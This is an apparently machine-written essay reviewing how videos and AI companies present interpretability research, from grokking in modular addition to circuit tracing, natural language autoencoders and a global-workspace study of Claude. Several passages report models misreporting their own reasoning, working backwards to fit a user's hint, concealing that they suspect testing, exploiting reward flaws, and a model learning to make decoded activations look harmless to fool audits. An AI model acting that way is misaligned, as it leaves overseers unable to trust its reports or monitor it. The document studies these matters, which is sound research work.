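These are the coordinates of a hand on a clock face that moves 4/113 of a turn for each step in x. The hand for 50 stands at 200/113 of a turn, or 87/113 after dropping a full turn. The hand for 80 stands at 94/113. Adding the two gives 181/113, or 68/113 after dropping a full turn, which is where the hand for the correct answer, 17, stands. Adding a multiple of 113 to x doesn't change the hand's position, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

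The network can't add the angles directly, since it has only their cosines and sines. Welch shows that it uses a rule from trigonometry, here with w for 8π/113:

cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy) = cos(w(x + y))

A similar rule gives the sine of the sum. For each possible answer c, the last set of weights then combines these values into

cos(w(x + y − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

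According to the notes, some neurons' activations peak in diagonal bands, where x and y have particular sums. A unit that detected the answer 65, for instance, would have to peak when the inputs sum to 65 or to 178, which is 65 + 113. A single wave at Welch's frequency isn't selective enough for that, because it repeats about every 28 steps. Its value for a sum of 93 is 0.998, almost the same as for 65.

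The network therefore adds up several waves. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns per 113 steps. At the correct answer, all five cosines are 1, for a total of 5. For an answer that is off by 8, they are 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, which add up to about 1.4. Welch's frequency of 4 does not appear in this network or in the four others the researchers trained the same way, so he was evidently showing a network of his own.

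The wave component that Welch left out of one illustration is proportional to

cos(2π × 4x/113) × cos(2π × 109y/113)

Since 109 is 113 − 4, the second cosine equals cos(2π × 4y/113) whenever y is a whole number. The missing term therefore has the same shape as the product of cosines in the trigonometric rule, and leaving it out changes only the height of the pattern. Welch was right that the term would have added nothing to the explanation.

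### Where the multiplication happens

Networks add easily, but the trigonometric rule also requires products such as cos(wx)cos(wy). In a technical note, Welch says that a network could form these products in either the ReLU neurons or the attention layer. He writes that Nanda and colleagues had suggested the ReLU neurons, but he found more evidence of products in the attention layer of his own network.

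Neurons can multiply two numbers by approximating a square, because (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q², which includes the product pq. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small network solves modular addition exactly if its neurons square their summed inputs. If the neurons use ReLU instead, the network gets close enough.

Attention can multiply more directly. An attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads from the two numbers. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the share of x in that average is close to

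½ + α(cos(wx) − cos(wy))

plus similar terms with sines, and y receives the remainder. If the head reads cos(wx) from one number and cos(wy) from the other, the average is

½(cos(wx) + cos(wy)) + α(cos(wx) − cos(wy))²

Multiplying out the square produces −2α cos(wx)cos(wy), the product that the rule needs.

Nanda and colleagues describe this mechanism in an appendix, and they say in the main text that the calculation happens in both attention and the neurons. Welch's finding therefore contradicts their paper less than he implies in his note. In their network, two of the four attention heads form products, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two only strengthen the original waves. The ReLU neurons presumably form the products for the remaining three frequencies, so where the products form can differ between frequencies even within a single network.

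*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports Welch's emphasis on attention. The researchers trained networks with progressively weaker attention on the same kind of task, using a modulus of 59 instead of 113. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the method in Welch's video, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm, while those with weak attention tended to learn a different one that doesn't require multiplication.

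Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain the ReLU neurons in much more detail. They point out that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into these neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave sideways, and its output weights have a phase of 2φ. Together the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. With s for half the angle of the sum and t for the angle of a candidate answer, the exact area is

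∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

over a full turn, and it is largest when the candidate is correct. The approximation was off by only 3 to 5%.

Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at the same value for every input, so their attention layer could not multiply. Their explanation covers what ReLU neurons do under that constraint. Welch's network had ordinary attention, so the explanation doesn't establish where the products arise in it.

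### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also explained what happens before the sudden improvement, using a measure called excluded loss that Welch covers towards the end of the video. They broke the network's output scores into waves, deleted the waves that the finished algorithm uses, and measured the loss on the training examples. Memorised answers are spread over all the waves, so the deletion did little harm at first, but this loss rose as the network came to rely more on the algorithm. They had to use training examples because the network was still failing on unseen pairs and had little performance to lose there.

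A companion measure, restricted loss, keeps only the algorithm's waves and deletes the rest. The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

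The network builds the algorithm during the long middle phase, while its test results are still poor. When the researchers removed everything except the important waves, they found that accuracy on unseen pairs was already improving in that phase. Test accuracy jumps when the network discards the memorised answers that had been masking the algorithm.

Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drives this process. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, each step removes 0.1% of a weight, so a weight that nothing else maintains halves in about 700 steps. Memorising thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than the algorithm does, so weight decay favours the algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. The machine-made notes don't mention weight decay, and a viewer who didn't hear about it might conclude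 that any network will understand its task if it trains for long enough.

Grokking depends on the training settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks to tell whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data. With more, they grokked, and with more still, they learned the general rule straight away. Too much weight decay stopped them from learning anything.

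In his last technical note, Welch says that at 28:00 he doesn't show the 8π/113 wave being removed from the network's final output, which is where Nanda and colleagues remove their waves. Their main version also deletes all five important frequencies together, and they plot the effect of deleting one at a time only in an appendix. These simplifications don't change the idea, because in either version the loss rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

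Excluded loss would be more useful for safety if researchers could use it to predict that a model was about to gain an ability. Nanda and colleagues had a similar use in mind, and they mention research in which making a model slightly larger suddenly led it to exploit flaws in its reward. But they had to know which waves the finished network used before they could calculate excluded loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as typical of such measures, which researchers derive from a finished mechanism and then apply to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would occur.

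### How much do we actually understand?

The best evidence that people understand this network is that they can replace parts of it with formulas, a stricter test than most explanations in interpretability have passed. Nanda and colleagues replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, because the formula left out remaining irregularities that made the network's predictions worse. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry these waves, the network did worse than guessing.

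The account still has gaps. A simple formula with one frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79. One frequency appears in the lookup table but plays no significant part later. The neurons' inner workings were a black box in 2023, and Yip and colleagues have explained them only for networks with fixed attention. Nanda has said that he and his colleagues didn't fully understand some details of this model. Welch's title is fair if "understand" means knowing the algorithm and being able to test it, but too strong if it means accounting for every weight.

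It is also a claim about particular networks, not about how networks in general do modular addition. Zhong and colleagues discovered an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two hands. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 6 on a clock, so the line identifies the answer.

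The method fails when the hands point in opposite directions. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks compensate by using several circles. One of them was right 33% of the time with only its main circle and 91% of the time with three. With all six it made no mistakes, so nobody could tell it apart from a network that uses the Clock algorithm by its answers alone.

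Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention, so ordinary training might produce more circles. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in all five networks they trained with their main settings. Still, someone who examined a new network after watching the video could easily find something that Welch's explanation doesn't cover.

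The distinction between the two algorithms is also less clear than it seemed. Yip and colleagues studied networks that should use the Pizza algorithm, but found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main example's output, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. They traced this to weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which correct the Pizza algorithm where it fails. They found this only at the end of 2024, although the task is one of the most closely studied in the field.

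The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has about 227,000 parameters, based on the dimensions in their paper. GPT-3 has roughly 770,000 times as many, and no single formula describes its task. Whether the smaller network is the most complex model that anyone understands depends on whether a partial explanation counts, because researchers have explained parts of InceptionV1, a much larger network, but not the whole of it.

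### Counting characters in Claude

Near the end of the video, Welch turns to an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. He had discussed the study with two of the researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee. To break text into lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line and determine whether the next word will fit. This is difficult because the model processes text as tokens rather than letters.

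According to the notes on the Welch Labs video, the model represents the character count as a position on a curve in six dimensions. Attention then rotates one such curve relative to another to measure the distance between positions. A curve is useful because it lets a dot product peak at a particular count. With a single direction, the dot product could only keep rising or keep falling as the count grows, so it couldn't pick out one value.

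A circle gives a simplified version of the mechanism. Suppose each character moves a hand by 2 degrees. After 72 characters the hand points to 144 degrees, while a line width of 80 corresponds to 160 degrees. If attention rotates the first hand forward by 16 degrees, the two line up exactly when eight characters remain. The strength of the match is

cos(θ(width − count − 8))

where θ is 2 degrees. Apart from the fixed rotation, this has the same form as the cosine with which the small network picks out its answer. If the notes are right about the mechanism, a large model trained on ordinary text uses geometry much like that of a network that can only add.

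The example keeps viewers from dismissing the rest of the video as being only about a toy model. It also introduces something that Welch's 2024 video on sparse autoencoders may have left out, since sparse autoencoders look for features that are single directions, and a count on a curve doesn't fit that description well. But line breaking is a narrow skill, and researchers can check the answer exactly. They could guess in advance that the model must represent a count, but they have no comparable guess about what a model would represent while deciding whether to deceive someone.

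The chapter on Claude takes less than two and a half minutes of a 34-minute video. In his closing remarks, Welch cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of training a language model to summoning a ghost rather than building an animal. The video thus spends half an hour on how a model does arithmetic, which researchers have worked out, and ends with the idea that large models are alien. Nothing in the notes or the description suggests that Welch presents this as a threat. His video from three months earlier, which has a more frightening title, is more plausibly about one.

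## 2025 and 2026: AI companies explain their own interpretability research

Anthropic also makes its own videos about interpretability. On 27 March 2025 it published two papers on circuit tracing, a method that maps the causal links between features as a model turns a prompt into an output. A film and a blog post, both called *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, presented the results to the public. That August, three of the researchers discussed the work on camera with a colleague. Because the film lacks a reliable transcript, the post is the best guide to what Anthropic told a general audience in March.

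### How circuit tracing works

Sparse autoencoders show which features are active at one point in a model but not how those features lead to others, as Nanda and colleagues had expected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) address this limitation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by replacing the model's neurons with components that are easier to interpret.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the model's MLPs will add to the residual stream instead of reproducing the activations it reads. Its dictionary contains 30 million features across all layers. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a "replacement model" that does roughly what Claude does.

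The researchers then correct the replacement model for one prompt. Wherever its numbers differ from Claude's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns and keep them fixed, so the method doesn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another.

With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and a program can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed:

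contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node. The total is 1.7, and the error node's share, about 18%, is unexplained. An attribution graph has an arrow for each contribution. The program removes the minor ones, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

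The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on Claude itself. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to give "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Replacing the Texas features with those for a place that isn't an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

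Some of the agreement between graph and model was guaranteed, because Lindsey and colleagues fixed the activations in the layers before a chosen point and the features there had to behave as the graph predicted. They explain this and give most weight to changes in Claude's answers, where the graph could have been wrong.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the Dallas experiment accurately but leaves out half of the conclusion. In the post, Claude combines two facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A reader of the post would think the experiment had ruled out memorisation.

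### Adding one way and explaining another

The best-known example is 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One gives an approximate sum, near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it reached the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the carrying method it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, but developed its own way of adding during training, without such examples to copy.

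The last-digit feature is also active in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and Claude predicts 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude has a reusable way of adding, since a memorised table of sums would not help with citations.

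A dictionary of separate features tends to represent any calculation as a set of lookup entries, even if the model uses something smoother, such as the waves in the small network that Welch explained in December. Neither the post nor the example makes this limit of the explanation obvious, although Anthropic does warn in general terms that some of what it sees may come from its tools.

Anthropic also reports in the post that when Claude is asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes writes out a calculation that the researchers found no evidence it had performed. This is weak support for the claim that no calculation took place, because the researchers' tool captures only a fraction of what the model does. The result with a hint is more convincing, because when a user suggested an answer, the researchers could see Claude working backwards from it to find intermediate steps that would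 fit.

### A quarter, a fifth and a fraction

Lindsey and colleagues say near the start of their paper that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they publish are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even these capture only a small part of the mechanisms involved. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the relevant features.

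The post leaves out both figures. It does say that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of work. The method usually fails to show anything satisfying, but a reader would take these serious admissions to mean that it always works and always shows part of the computation. The post also states without qualification that Claude plans its words in advance when writing poetry.

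The researchers seem to have been franker in the August discussion, *Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think*. According to notes titled *Interpretability*, which appear to be machine-made, they said that their microscope works about 20% of the time. The notes may not preserve the exact wording and don't specify what counts as working. If the figure is right, it is slightly lower than the paper's quarter, but close enough that the two could be the same rough estimate.

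Viewers may not have remembered the 20% figure. *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), another set of notes on the discussion, omits it, and so does Strad, a recent graduate who listed six insights from the video on a forum. Strad thought researchers could probably come to understand language models fully, because they are so much easier to study than brains. That optimism is reasonable as far as access goes, but a viewer who remembered the figure might have been more cautious.

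Journalists added to the impression of success. On the day of publication, Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that the researchers claimed a fundamental breakthrough.

### "It doesn't"

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a large YouTube channel, drew the opposite conclusion in her six-minute video *New Research Reveals How AI "Thinks" (It Doesn't)*, released on 8 April 2025, twelve days after the papers. In the video's description, she says the research shows that current AI can't understand its own "thought processes" and is therefore nowhere near conscious. Her full argument in the video may be more careful.

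She presumably has the addition example in mind, and she is right about it. Lindsey and colleagues agree that the model lacks insight into its own ability in that case. But they also report evidence that points the other way. Claude has features that are active for unfamiliar names and lead it to say that it can't answer, and other features that suppress these when the subject is familiar. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know, plays chess. This basic form of self-knowledge can go wrong, but it doesn't fit a flat statement that the model can't understand its own processes.

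The title makes a stronger claim than the description. Whether the research shows that AI doesn't think depends on what thinking requires. If it requires describing one's own steps accurately, Claude fails when it explains how it added 36 and 59, but people can't explain how they recognise a face either. If it only requires forming an intermediate idea and using it to reach an answer, the Dallas experiment is evidence that Claude thinks. The papers don't settle which definition is better, and they don't test for consciousness.

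Anthropic's own title also assumes an answer, since it refers to tracing a model's "thoughts". A viewer who saw only the two titles would think Hossenfelder and Anthropic disagreed about the experiments' findings, but they mostly disagree about whether to use the word "thoughts".

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method whose output is much easier to read than a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two further copies of the language model being studied. One, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original list.

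The two train together to reduce the error:

error = |original activations − reconstructed activations|²

The idea is that the reconstructor needs an informative description to succeed. If the activations represent that the user seems to speak Russian and the verbalizer doesn't mention it, the reconstruction will be worse. No one has to label anything or decide in advance what to look for.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could do just as well with a private code. To keep the text in ordinary language, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style. After the initial training, the models account for about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. The finished versions account for 60 to 80%, which still leaves a typical error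 of 45 to 63% of an activation's typical distance from the average.

The researchers tested the method on the rhyme from the 2025 paper, using Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer produced text about a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and shifted Claude's activations in the direction of the difference between the two outputs. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. The verbalizer's text is therefore only loosely connected to what Claude does next.

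An early version of the same model provided a more useful test, because it sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The explanations suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That guess proved right when it led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The explanations also contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might claim that it mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for repeated themes. This is sensible, but a fluent paragraph is easier to trust than a list of features, and a video that showed only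 one paragraph would hide the need to compare several.

The most important use for safety is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the explanations indirectly. The explanations mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't show that any single explanation is correct.

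They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This result partly addresses the doubt that Anthropic's 2025 exercise left about whether auditors need interpretability tools. One of the lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni, had helped show that sparse autoencoders rarely beat simpler methods, so the team had good reason to include a practical test.

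*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, warns that if developers rewarded a model whenever its decoded activations looked harmless, the model would learn to make them look harmless, and the decoding tool would lose its value for audits.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something with a role similar to the brain's "global workspace". Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, while a small part enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. People can report, control and reason with what is in this workspace.

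They find it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream would change the stream in the final layer, at the same word or any later one. They average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which stands in for all the layers that would normally follow:

word scores = output weights × (J × activations)

(The full version also rescales the numbers before the last step.) The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

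Averaging across contexts is essential. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.9 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.9 in the other half, while another always raises it by 0.4. The first may look more important on a single prompt, but its average effect is zero. The lens therefore picks out the second, which makes "spider" available in every context.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article on a site for sharing AI models, explains the experiments well. In one, Claude read a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García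 Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The most interesting result is that Claude can write in Spanish without the representation that lets it reason about Spanish. When the researchers heavily suppressed the workspace, its performance on a multi-step reasoning task fell almost to zero, but Claude could still write fluently. Stronger suppression also damaged its fluency, so the two abilities are not completely separate.

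The swaps don't always work. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the answer to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. The article reports that, over a range of such cases, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the words it finds account for about 10% of the variance in the activations.

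The workspace also helps explain the addition example. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Claude seems able to hold and report these intermediate results, while the way it does each step may be among the automatic processes that it can't report. Similarly, people can say what a sentence means but not how they worked out its meaning. If this is right, Hossenfelder was correct that Claude can't explain how it adds, but we can't infer much from this about the rest of its processing.

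Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also acknowledge large differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, while a transformer's layers run in one direction for each new token.

Before publication, Anthropic asked outside experts for comments, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the report was still changing, partly in response. Their questions probably improved the report, but they are less independent than later critics would be, because they took part and because the result supports their own theory.

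### How channels covered the workspace paper

The coverage came mainly from podcasts and news programmes. In *AI:AM Highlights*, Labenz and Narayanan (2026) discussed what the paper might mean for interpretability and safety. AI For Humans, a weekly show that promises fun and no doom, linked to the paper and to Anthropic's own video. Neither Welch Labs nor 3Blue1Brown appears to have made a video about it in the first few months. It is less clear whether any explainer channel covered natural language autoencoders.

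The most detailed criticism came from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*. In *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, a 2026 episode of his podcast, he describes a language model as rows of scholars who pass a prompt from table to table. The scholars at each table write notes around the words, building on the notes from earlier tables. He compares the result to a page of the Talmud, with a short text in the middle and commentary around it. The analogy explains the residual stream very well without mathematics.

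Newport thinks the research is good but calls Anthropic's presentation of it "disingenuous". He objects to phrases about silent thoughts and to the emphasis on Claude having developed the workspace on its own. He correctly points out that every neural network learns its internal patterns without anyone programming them. He also reads out a post on X that concluded Claude is conscious, so his worry about the effect on the public has some basis. His claim that Anthropic presents the research this way to make people forget to ask how it will make a profit is speculation.

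He mainly argues that the lens confirmed what everyone already believed, because later layers obviously use notes from earlier ones. This argument explains the spider example but not the Spanish passage. The analogy of scholars and notes doesn't predict that a model could lose the ability to identify the language it is reading while continuing to write in it. The claim that a small set of representations is used for reasoning but not for routine processing could have turned out false.

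Newport also complains that Anthropic publishes glorified press releases and won't let its researchers write real papers. But the passages he reads come from the public post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which he calls the paper. The actual paper is long and technical, gives the formula for the lens, and lists the lens's shortcomings. Some of the misunderstanding is Anthropic's fault, because its post and film reach far more people than the paper will. Still, a critic should check the full paper before accusing a company of hiding the details.

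### Relying on the people who build the models

Independent channels depend on the companies too. The two Anthropic researchers who discussed line breaking with Welch worked on circuit tracing, and Sanderson's Michael Jordan example came from DeepMind.

There is a strong case that having companies explain their own research makes the videos more accurate. Only Anthropic can look inside Claude, so nobody else can say which experiments failed or what a graph leaves out. Researchers can also correct a script before the video is released. They often speak more frankly in conversation than their employer does in its publicity, as the 20% figure suggests. Company researchers don't always defend their field, either. Nanda had lowered his hopes for interpretability by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast.

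The case against relying on companies' own explanations is more about selection than honesty. Anthropic's researchers get satisfying results from about a quarter of their prompts, choose the most interesting of these for a paper, and then select from those for a post or film. A video maker who starts from the film selects again. Each step can be accurate and still lead viewers to overestimate further how often the method works. The video maker is also unlikely to hear about subjects that no company has worked on, or from critics such as Hendrycks.

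It is hard to say how much this has affected the channels. They haven't covered the 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders, but that doesn't show whether they were affected, because some of those tests came from DeepMind, and a video maker with contacts there could easily have heard of them. Video makers also have plenty of people to ask outside the AI companies, since Sharkey and colleagues include researchers from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and King's College London, as well as non-profit groups such as EleutherAI.

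Makers can also check some claims themselves. Neuronpedia offers public versions of both 2026 methods for open models. The *J-Space* article reports a test of the lens on Gemma, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before an older method showed anything similar. One prompt on a small model doesn't confirm what Anthropic reports about Claude, but it gave readers a result that came from one person using a free model, not from the company.
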